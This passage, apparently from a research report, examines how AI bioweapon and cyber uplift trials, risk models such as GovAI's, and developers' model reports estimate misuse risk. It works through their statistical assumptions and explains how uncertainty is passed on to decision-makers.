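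The figures Vaccaro and colleagues use in this example are illustrative and should not reassure anyone. With the same figures, a stand-in with a similarity of zero would still have a 68 per cent chance of being valid. A stand-in also counts as valid if the correlation between uplift on the two tasks is just 0.25, so it may explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in the target. Researchers would need results on harmful tasks to estimate the real figures, and they cannot get those results for weapons. In practice, evaluators assume that uplift is the same on both tasks. Ho and Berg point out that this assumption could overstate uplift if the stand-in is too easy or the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would lack. It could understate uplift if an attacker has more time and determination than the volunteers.

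Evaluators may estimate the chance of completing a whole attack by multiplying the success rates for its steps. This assumes the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The assumption is usually wrong for people, because someone who is careful and persistent at one task tends to be so at the next.

Multiplying success rates as if tasks were independent can understate the chance of completing all of them, as the planning figures for the Active Site trial show. Hong and colleagues assumed that 53 per cent of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5 per cent at DNA assembly and 42 per cent at virus production. Multiplying these gives 13 per cent for all three tasks. Allowing for an expected correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production raised the prediction to 18.8 per cent. For the AI group, the same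 allowance raised it from about 31 to 40.4 per cent.

We can compare the actual results in the same way. In the internet group, 42 of 76 people succeeded at cell culture. The trial's risk ratios and confidence intervals imply that about 14 succeeded at DNA assembly and 9 at virus production. In the AI group, 53 of 77 succeeded at cell culture, about 12 at DNA assembly and about 14 at virus production.

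| All three core tasks | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rates multiplied | about 1.2% | about 2.0% |
| People expected to finish if the tasks were independent | about 1 | about 1.5 |
| People who finished | 5 | 4 |
| Observed completion rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nine people finished, compared with the two or three expected if success at each task were independent. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so multiplying by both rates counts the same obstacle twice. Leaving out the cell culture rate raises the prediction to about four people, still fewer than half of those who finished. People who left the trial early also counted as failing every task they had not completed, which made results across tasks more correlated.

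The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90 per cent chance of success at every step and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average success rate is 50 per cent at each step, so multiplying the averages over five steps gives about 3 per cent. In fact, about 30 per cent of attackers complete all five, nearly all of them from the more able half.

Assuming that the tasks are independent also affects the estimate of uplift. Multiplying the trial's risk ratios for the three tasks gives about 1.6, while the observed ratio for completing all three was 0.79. The interval around the observed ratio includes both values, so the trial cannot show which is closer to the truth.

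Trials also omit steps, which makes a whole attack look easier than it is. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. For safety, they kept the tasks biologically unconnected. Participants received ready-made DNA for virus production, so a mistake in DNA assembly could not ruin the next task, though it might in a real project. Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks assumes the tasks are independent, which makes finishing all the tested steps look too hard, but it also leaves out the untested steps, which makes the whole attack look too easy.

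A better trial would have the same people complete connected steps in order, each using what they made in the previous step. Where that is impossible, experts can estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these estimates for a single plan does not require the steps to be independent. However, averaging the estimates for each step across all the plans before multiplying reintroduces the error of treating the steps as independent.

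### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tried to settle many of these choices before collecting data. Their Threshold Exceedance Framework sets rules for who may take part in a trial, which parts of an attack the trial must cover, and what results count as material uplift.

The default attacker in the framework has a little scientific training. Participants in the chemical tests, for example, needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have completed a degree in one. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because such people could not act on a model's instructions, and people with more training partly because their expertise would inflate the measured uplift. The second reason is unconvincing for a randomised comparison, since both groups would contain experts and their existing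 ability would largely cancel out. The rule also excludes the partly trained people whom SecureBio considers the most likely first offenders.

Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants. Each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological or radiological attack, or for smuggling nuclear material. Some worked without the model, some had it from the start, and some wrote a plan without it, then revised that plan with the model on a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Since an attacker might have months to prepare, the experts did not mark plans down for brevity if the writer could clearly have added the missing detail with more time. This rule is an explicit default assumption about the difference in effort between volunteers and attackers.

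An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, equalled at least 10 per cent of the rating scale, and appeared both when participants wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, an increase in the chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent would not count, because it is only 9 points, even though the chance has risen tenfold.

The framework also makes the test for each comparison stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With 25 comparisons, a p-value would have to be below 0.002 instead of 0.05. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. For safety research, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend putting more weight on avoiding missed effects than on avoiding false alarms. They want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and they warn that strict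 corrections can hide real risks.

Another rule sets how likely a model-assisted plan must be to succeed before it counts as reliable. Gupta and colleagues based this rule on records of past plots. The table shows the thresholds for delivering a weapon or, in the nuclear case, for obtaining and smuggling material.

| Type of plan | Past cases | Cases that reached this stage | Threshold | Estimate for plans made with the model |
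|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 plots | 214 | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | 89 plots | 23 | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | 42 plots | 3 | 7% | 23% |
| Nuclear | 23 thefts or transfers | 4 | 17% | 8% |

These thresholds are lowest for the types of attack where past plotters succeeded least often. A radiological plan with an 8 per cent chance of success would count as reliable, while a chemical plan with a 50 per cent chance would not. The rule therefore tests whether people using the model would do better than past plotters, not how dangerous they would be.

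The framework also uses the lower of two average estimates of the chance of success, one from technical experts and one from specialists in terrorist operations. This choice sounds cautious but can make a model look safer. For biological plans, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6 per cent and the operations specialists put it at 19.6 per cent. The threshold was 4 per cent, so the plans fell below it only because the framework used the lower figure. This did not change the overall result, because the plans also missed other criteria.

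Only the radiological plans met every criterion. Amazon then added training and filters, and the modified model fell below the thresholds when Gupta and colleagues repeated the test. They acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success remain untested. They also expect the exact thresholds to need revision as models improve. Because the rules are written down, critics can dispute a particular number, such as the 10 per cent minimum, and work out how a different one would change the result.

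### The gaps and the assumptions that fill them

| Gap | Data that exist | Usual assumption | Probable error | What would replace the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score to assisted person | Many scores, but only about a dozen dissimilar studies of people | A higher score means more help in practice | Overstates help with laboratory work, but could miss a sudden jump | Many comparable trials, and benchmarks based on where participants got stuck |
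| Tested model to next model | A few written tasks that developers repeated with newer models | The old result still applies | Understates the danger if the old trial found no clear uplift | Trials that compare older and newer models directly |
| Tested effort to determined effort | Tests with better tools, and trials with brief training | The tested effort is the most anyone would make | Understates what users could achieve, unless safeguards block them | Trials that vary training, tools and time |
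| Volunteer to attacker | Results from students and professionals, and a few past attacks | Both gain equally, and the attacker is a novice | Unclear for uplift, and may miss early help to experts | Separate trials for novices, partly trained people and experts |
| Stand-in task to harmful task | Results on stand-ins only | Uplift is the same on both | Unknown | Checks on similar harmless tasks, which can replace only part of it |
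| Separate tasks to whole attack | One trial of three core laboratory tasks | Steps are independent, and untested steps can be ignored | Independence understates completion, while ignoring steps overstates it | Trials that follow the same people through connected steps |

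## Turning uplift into an estimate of risk

Some researchers put a number on each of these gaps and multiply the numbers to estimate how much harm an AI system would add. Their models differ in detail but share a basic formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The AI system's effect is the result with the system minus the result without it. Human trials can help estimate the chance of success. The other inputs have to come from historical records, surveys or the modeller's judgement.

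### The GovAI model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, presents a model of this kind for biology. It estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The model leaves out states, larger groups, and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person.

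The model has six inputs. The table shows their values without AI, for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Education and wealth statistics |
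| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert estimates |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% | Past plots, adjusted by judgement |
| Share who try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Past plots and other kinds of violence |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Mostly private conversations with experts |
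| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

The number of people has the best support. For science graduates, Righetti starts with 435,000 new American graduates a year, then multiplies by 25 to cover 25 years of graduates, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives about 23 million, which Righetti rounds to 20 million in the model.

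The laboratory success rates are much less certain. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0 to 5 per cent chance of success and highly skilled people a 55 to 75 per cent chance. In a later survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records, the median answers implied success rates of about 1 per cent for science graduates and 11 per cent for PhDs. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even people with PhDs would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

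These rates also depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those who try for a month, about 32 per cent would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. In the survey, the median success rate for science graduates was 0.8 per cent after three months and 7 per cent after a year, so most successes would come from the few who continue for a year.

Someone who can make a virus still has to get restricted materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. If each of these four steps fails 30 per cent of the time, 24 per cent of people get through all of them. In a database of past plots, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one, or 21 per cent. (The model's summary tables label this input as the share of people who would be stopped, but the calculation uses it as a success rate.)

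The share of people who try is the hardest input to estimate. An estimate based on past plots is about 0.01 per million science graduates per year, while one based on attempts to assassinate American presidents is 0.1. If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, the rates in the table imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, far more than appear in the public record. Righetti argues that the record misses many cases. Some specialists thought the true number of people in the United States who intended to use the poison ricin was over 30 times the official count.

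For PhDs, multiplying the first five inputs gives a yearly chance of about 0.12 per cent:

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 × 0.20 = 0.0012

The other two groups add 0.04 percentage points, for a total of 0.16 per cent. Righetti's simulation gives 0.15 per cent. Without AI, about three-quarters of the risk comes from the smallest and most skilled group.

### The gains that the model assumes

The main AI scenario combines two hypothetical test results. In a three-month randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. In a planning study, AI helps science graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1.0 per cent, with a range from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

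The trial would cover only science graduates, so the model also needs assumptions about the other groups. The gains it assumes are not constant across groups, either as a ratio or as a difference.

| Group | Laboratory success without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Support for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | Judgement that AI able to help graduates would also help PhDs, but proportionally less |
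| Science graduates | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points | The scenario's definition |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | No stated reason |

The ratio for others would be 20 if their starting rate were 0.05 per cent, the figure Righetti uses in one table. A smaller ratio for PhDs is reasonable, because the graduates' ratio would give them an impossible success rate of 220 per cent. But if every group gained 10 percentage points, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, almost entirely because of the 200 million others. If every group had the same odds ratio, the yearly chance would be about 1.4 per cent.

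In this scenario, Righetti also doubles the rate of attempts for science graduates and others, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something when they expect to succeed. The next table adds the changes one at a time, using the central values. Its totals are slightly higher than those from the simulation.

| Changes so far | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
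| PhDs' laboratory success also rises to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success also rises to 1% | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.14% |

The gain an uplift trial would measure accounts for only about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the doubling of attempts, which no uplift trial could measure. The doubling's share depends on the order of the steps. If it came first, it would add only 0.04 points, because few people outside the PhD group could succeed at that stage.

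The planning study, by contrast, does not change the share of people assumed to succeed outside the laboratory, which stays at 26 per cent for both graduates and others. Righetti assumes that once AI makes laboratory work easier, the people who succeed at it will be less capable on average, and that AI's help with planning roughly offsets this.

The 10-point gain may not carry over exactly from a trial to the risk model. Trial participants have three months to succeed, but Righetti estimates that most would-be attackers give up sooner, so the gain among attackers could be smaller. It could also be larger among those who persist for a year.

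The best available trial, by Active Site, suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 had not reached this threshold. The share of participants who completed all three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI (95 per cent interval for the difference: about −9 to +6 points). Participants had eight weeks to work on harmless, unconnected tasks, so the comparison with the threshold is rough.

### Carrying uncertainty through the chain

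Each input has a range as well as a central value. For science graduates, the range for laboratory success without AI is 0.1 to 4 per cent. Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends would give a range that is far too wide, because all six inputs are very unlikely to be at the same extreme.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by repeated random sampling:

1. Describe each input by a probability distribution that matches its range.
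2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values and record the result.
4. Repeat many times. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations.
5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and the central 90 per cent form the reported range.

For science graduates without AI, multiplying the high ends of the six ranges gives a result about 45 million times the product of the low ends. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, the middle 90 per cent of simulated results spans a factor of about 2,900. But if the experts who overestimate how many PhDs would try also overestimate how many graduates would, drawing the two numbers independently will make the final range too narrow.

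The simulation's median estimates are 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. Expected harm is the average, which is higher than the median because a few runs have very high death tolls. If the results with AI follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their average is close to 58,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. A developer comparing the simulation's results with a limit on expected harm should therefore use the average.

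Under the same two assumptions, each input contributes to the spread in expected deaths in proportion to the square of the logarithm of its range.

| Input, without AI | Range for PhDs | Share of the spread | Range for science graduates | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10-fold | 10% | 4-fold | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 10-fold | 10% | 40-fold | 21% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 2.5-fold | 2% | 7-fold | 6% |
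| Share who try | 100-fold | 38% | 100-fold | 33% |
| Chance of an epidemic | 4-fold | 3% | 4-fold | 3% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100-fold | 38% | 100-fold | 33% |

A laboratory uplift trial measures only one of these inputs, laboratory success. Even a trial that gave the exact success rate for science graduates would narrow the range for that group only from about 2,900-fold to 1,200-fold, because most of the uncertainty comes from how many people would try and how many would die.

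The range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is wide even without AI, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a factor of 70. With AI it runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent, a factor of 85. On a logarithmic scale, the range without AI is about 96 per cent as wide as the range with it. AI mainly moves the whole range upward, by a factor of about seven. The scenario treats the trial's result as known, but a developer with a real trial would have to account for its statistical error as well.

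The same unknowns affect the risk estimates with and without AI, so the overlap between their ranges does not mean that AI might add nothing. If very few people want to start an epidemic, both risks are near the bottom of their ranges, but AI still multiplies the risk. The sevenfold increase is therefore less uncertain than either level of risk, although it depends on the assumed gains.

### Asking experts for the inputs

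When data are missing, modellers often use expert elicitation, asking specialists for numerical estimates by a fixed procedure. Righetti recruited six subject experts and five forecasters to review the GovAI model. They read a draft and gave a low and a high value for each input. They thought the true value had a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one. They then saw what their inputs implied and could give a different final answer if the result looked wrong. After reading a summary of everyone's reasons, they could revise their estimates.

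The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1 per cent without AI to 0.6 per cent with it (range 0.1 to 3.3 per cent). Among the six experts alone, the estimate rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's sevenfold one. They expected AI to raise the number of people able to make a virus to 350,000, while Righetti's model gives 981,000.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's estimates and may have stayed close to them. The method of combining answers also hides disagreement. The group's range runs from the median of the low values to the median of the high ones, yet for several inputs some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. If three experts gave ranges of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1 per cent and 1 to 10 per cent, the medians would produce a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent, the same as the middle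 expert's. Drawing simulated values equally from all three experts would give a range of about 0.015 to 6.5 per cent.

### A cyber model built on benchmarks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine experts' judgments in this second way. They model nine kinds of cyberattack and divide each into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. To get the yearly economic damage, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

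Baseline values come from reports on real attacks, case studies and expert review, which makes this model better supported than the GovAI one. The estimates of AI's effect are based on two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and BountyBench. Experts looked at tasks from the benchmarks and estimated how each input to the model would change if an AI system could do tasks that difficult. The model therefore relies on expert judgement to link measured benchmark scores to real attacks.

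Nine experts made these estimates in a Delphi study, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between. The estimates covered only one of the nine kinds of attack. For wider coverage, Murray and colleagues asked language models to play the part of experts. For probabilities, the models' estimates were close to the human experts'. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models often predicted much less uplift than the human experts did, and they were more confident, especially at high levels of AI ability. Using the models' estimates may therefore make both the risk and the uncertainty look smaller.

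The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers or the amount of damage has no such limit. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable systems.

For seven of the nine kinds of attack, estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. It rose further under the assumption that AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single input explained the increase across all the attacks, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the comparisons as a demonstration of the method.

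### Attacker tiers and a one-billion-dollar test

A model from July 2026 applies the same approach to the thresholds that developers set. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wanted a common scale for comparing thresholds that companies word differently. They sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals who attack in large numbers (AT1) to groups with the abilities of a state (AT5). For each type of attack they calculate:

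added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

In this model, AI raises the number of attempts and, for the three lowest tiers, also the success rate. The harm per success stays fixed.

The evidence on AI ability comes from a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a system with Mythos Preview's ability, available to the public through an ordinary developer account, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. About 73 per cent of that harm would come from the two lowest tiers, mainly from phishing, email fraud and common malware.

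Anterola and colleagues compare this total with $1 billion, one of the thresholds above which California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic. The law's threshold applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference point.

Used this way, the test is extremely easy to fail. The assumed cost of existing cybercrime is $500 billion a year, so an increase of just 0.2 per cent would reach the $1 billion limit. The estimated increase from public access is 13.6 per cent. Public access would therefore exceed the limit even if the inputs were somewhat different, mainly because the limit is so low compared with existing cybercrime. To get below it, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would allow, and no audit has shown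 that any existing safeguard achieves this.

Several other inputs are also assumptions:

- The $500 billion figure has a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar result scales with it.
- The researchers adjusted the baseline for each type of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. They describe the large share from the lowest tiers as a modelling choice.
- Defenders gain nothing from AI in the model. If better defence removed three-quarters of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.
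- The effects of restricting access are the researchers' own estimates, with no source.

Anterola and colleagues did not run a Monte Carlo simulation, so the $67.9 billion figure has no range of its own. They base their proposed threshold on a simpler test, under which a system would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate statistically above zero. Under the interval they chose, a single success meets that condition, however many attempts fail. The rule is easy to check, but it does not protect against one lucky run, as it was meant to.

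### Measuring safeguards in time

The models so far mostly describe what happens when people can use an AI system's full ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds the effect of safeguards by measuring an attacker's effort in time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one concerns a hypothetical developer. The inputs to its uplift model are the number of attempts per year, the damage from a success, how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and the chance of success after any given time. Testers then measure how much time getting around the safeguards would add to an attack.

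Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attackers give up after one month and half after six. Without AI, the first group never succeeds and the second succeeds 2 per cent of the time, an average of 1 per cent. With an unprotected AI system, the rates rise to 1 and 10 per cent, an average of 5.5 per cent. If safeguards take three months to evade, the first group gives up before getting any help. The second group has three months left to work with the AI's help, and 4 per cent of them succeed, so the average is 2 per cent. The safeguards cut the uplift from 4.5 percentage points to 1.

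Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer could make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same when AI becomes available. Righetti assumes that it doubles for most people, and this change raised the GovAI estimate from 0.69 to 1.14 per cent. A safety case that kept attempts fixed could therefore understate the risk considerably, unless the developer deliberately started with a high number of attempts.

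### The objection of false precision

Nobody has ever observed an epidemic that a lone attacker started on purpose, so a figure such as 1.05 per cent is not a measurement, though it looks like one. Critics object that multiplying several guesses gives a precise-looking number that is no better supported than the guesses themselves. Similar models can also support opposite conclusions, and Righetti cites two analyses of nuclear terrorism, from 2006 and 2009, as an example.

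Anterola and colleagues partly accept this objection. They estimated the harm from cyberattacks in dollars but declined to estimate the harm from biological attacks. Researchers can check a cyberattack estimate against records of real attacks, but modern history has essentially no sophisticated biological attacks to compare with a model. More expert panels could make the inputs more consistent without making them more accurate.

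As a compromise, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose that where history offers little guidance, assessors place a risk in a broad band, such as a factor of ten, instead of giving an exact probability. The GovAI result fits this form well. The central estimate rises from between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year to roughly 1 in 100, and the difference between Righetti's 1.0 per cent and the reviewers' 0.6 per cent no longer looks important.

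Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find where they disagree. If one expert calls the risk "serious" and another calls it "remote", both can fill in the GovAI model and may find that they agree about laboratory work and differ only about how many people would try. They would then know that police or intelligence records might settle their dispute, but another laboratory trial could not.

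This is a good argument for building the models, but a weaker one for relying on their totals. Refusing to give numbers would leave the same assumptions unstated. But an explicit model's range covers only uncertainty about its inputs. Righetti's range of 0.15 to 13 per cent does not account for an organised group using the same AI system, or for a way of causing harm that the model leaves out.

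## How uncertainty reaches the people who decide

Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic ranges from 0.15 to 13 per cent and uses six inputs that experts can dispute one by one. A company board, regulator or minister deciding about a model may receive a single sentence instead of the range and the inputs.

Suppose the developer's threshold in the invented trial with 200 novices is an uplift of 10 percentage points. The evaluator knows that the success rate was 5 points higher with AI, that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.3 to 12.3, and that the participants were students doing a harmless task. The safety team writes that the model gives "limited uplift". An executive tells the board that the model is below the threshold, and the company tells the minister that it tested the model and found it safe. Each statement looks like a reasonable summary of the one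 before, but the minister does not learn that the interval includes the threshold.

Decision-makers may also have little time to ask questions. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, some developers have left only hours or days between the test results and a model's release.

### The forms a result can take

The table shows five ways to report the invented trial.

| Form | What the board receives | What the board does not learn |
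|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The model is below the threshold | How close the result was, and how sure the evaluator is |
| Verbal judgement | The model gives limited uplift | How large an uplift counts as "limited" |
| Range | Uplift is between −2.3 and 12.3 points | Which values are more plausible, and whether attackers resemble students |
| Probability distribution | There is a 9 per cent chance that uplift exceeds 10 points | Which prior the analyst used, and whether attackers resemble students |
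| Probability with strength of knowledge | There is a 9 per cent chance, but the knowledge behind it is weak | How far the true figure could be from 9 per cent |

Trials that give a pass can warrant very different levels of confidence. A second trial with 400 people in each group and the same success rates would also give a pass. An analyst who initially considered every success rate equally plausible would put the chance that uplift exceeds 10 percentage points at about 9 per cent after the smaller trial and about 0.3 per cent after the larger one.

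Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, make the same point about hiring software. In their example, the average result meets a legal threshold, but a wider spread makes an unfair outcome over 60 per cent more likely. In the studies of such software that they reviewed, 75 per cent of results had no estimate of variability.

Verbal judgements can make weak evidence sound like a finding. In their list of uplift studies, Gupta and colleagues give the result of one Anthropic laboratory trial as "no evidence of uplift". The trial had eight participants, and the list includes no statistical method for it. Even if all eight had used the model and failed, their true success rate could have been as high as 31 per cent.

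A probability distribution contains more information, but it depends on the prior. The sceptical analyst from the first section, who expected little or no difference before the trial, would put the chance of exceeding 10 points at about 0.03 per cent instead of 9 per cent. A board that receives either figure without the prior cannot tell how much of it comes from the data.

None of these figures covers doubts about whether students resemble attackers. Risk specialists call such doubts epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that better evidence could reduce. Wilson and colleagues suggest expressing it as a range of probabilities, such as a 25 to 50 per cent chance, and comparing each end with a familiar event. In this example, 25 per cent is the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, and 50 per cent is the chance of getting heads in one toss.

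They also recommend rating the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. The rating describes the evidence, so a careful assessment based on poor data still gets "weak". Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among specialists that this is better than pairing a probability with other kinds of uncertainty statement, although the best way to communicate risk is still an open question. The rating is limited for AI because a board cannot infer from "weak" whether the danger is more likely to be higher or lower than the estimate.

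### What developers measured and what they concluded

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, also called model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticises the same developers' reasoning. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices.

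The table covers the biological tests. The fourth column gives the assumption each conclusion seems to require, though the developer might put it differently.

| Developer and model | What it measured | What it concluded | Assumption needed | Did it explain why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, with results at or above expert level on three | The model was close to giving novices meaningful help | A model can match experts on written questions and still not help novices enough | No |
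| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Several tests, many with their own thresholds, and an uplift trial | The model did not need the stricter safeguards | Results below those thresholds show that the model lacks the dangerous ability | Partly, but mostly not what the thresholds meant |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six multiple-choice tests, plus open-ended testing without published results | The model did not consistently or completely help with the key obstacles | Good multiple-choice answers do not amount to that kind of help | No |

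Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. One comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

OpenAI's report shows that the format of a test can hide progress. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asked for one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent, so a board that saw only those scores would conclude that nothing had changed. SecureBio later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

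Anthropic's uplift trial gave a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gupta and colleagues classify these as descriptive results, without a statistical test. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 might be dangerous and that Sonnet 4 was not. Stein-Perlman calls the threshold for this trial absurd and objects that being less capable than Opus 4 does not make Sonnet 4 safe. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described one set of biology tests as too easy to rule out danger. It left this warning out of its next report, where it noted that the new models were below the threshold on those tests.

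Developers' documents from 2026 also need careful summaries. In the trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, experts' plans scored much higher with AI, but graders considered none of them fully viable. A board might think the model added little if it heard only about viability, or that it helped a great deal if it heard only the scores. Judging the real danger from either result requires an assumption about how far an attacker could get with a flawed plan.

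Amazon's trial, also from 2026, relied on a similar assumption, that experts can predict from a written plan whether it would succeed. Gupta and colleagues stated this limitation, so readers can see that the conclusion depends on it.

### The criticism and possible answers

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers publish results that often look strong, then conclude that the model is safe without explaining why or saying what would change their minds. The scoring method can also change a result greatly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

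One reader of the essay answered that high thresholds may be reasonable because the tests do not require a model to remember things over long periods or to keep learning, so a model could do very well and still be of limited practical use. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it also makes the tests poor evidence of safety. The same reader could not see why, on this view, Anthropic would consider one of its new models possibly dangerous and the other not.

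Developers may have good reasons to withhold some information. Reed and colleagues suggest that details of how testers drew out a model's abilities could help attackers or competitors, and that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a fixed rule. They sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered any objections before publishing. They still think developers could announce in advance which results would indicate a higher risk, without committing to act on those results. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, so it would mainly have to publish them.

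### The STREAM standard

STREAM is an attempt to standardise what developers disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. The team behind it consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance to the threat:** which attackers and abilities the test concerns, what scores would show that the model has or lacks an ability, and a sample question.
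- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, what form the answers take, and who wrote and graded them.
- **Drawing out ability:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the instructions, tools and computing power that testers used.
- **Performance:** the average or best score, a measure of uncertainty, and the number of times testers ran the benchmark.
- **Comparison:** how people performed on the test, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison.
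- **Interpretation:** the conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, how performance may improve soon, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements.

A report gets one point for each of the 28 criteria it meets, or half a point if it meets only the minimum. It needs to meet all 28 to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

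The criteria on interpretation matter most to a board. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is an uplift of 30 percentage points among novices, and another is beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks. In another, three of eight safety staff disagree with the rating, outside reviewers support it two to one, and senior managers keep it but add monitoring. A board that received only the final rating would not know how close the decision had been.

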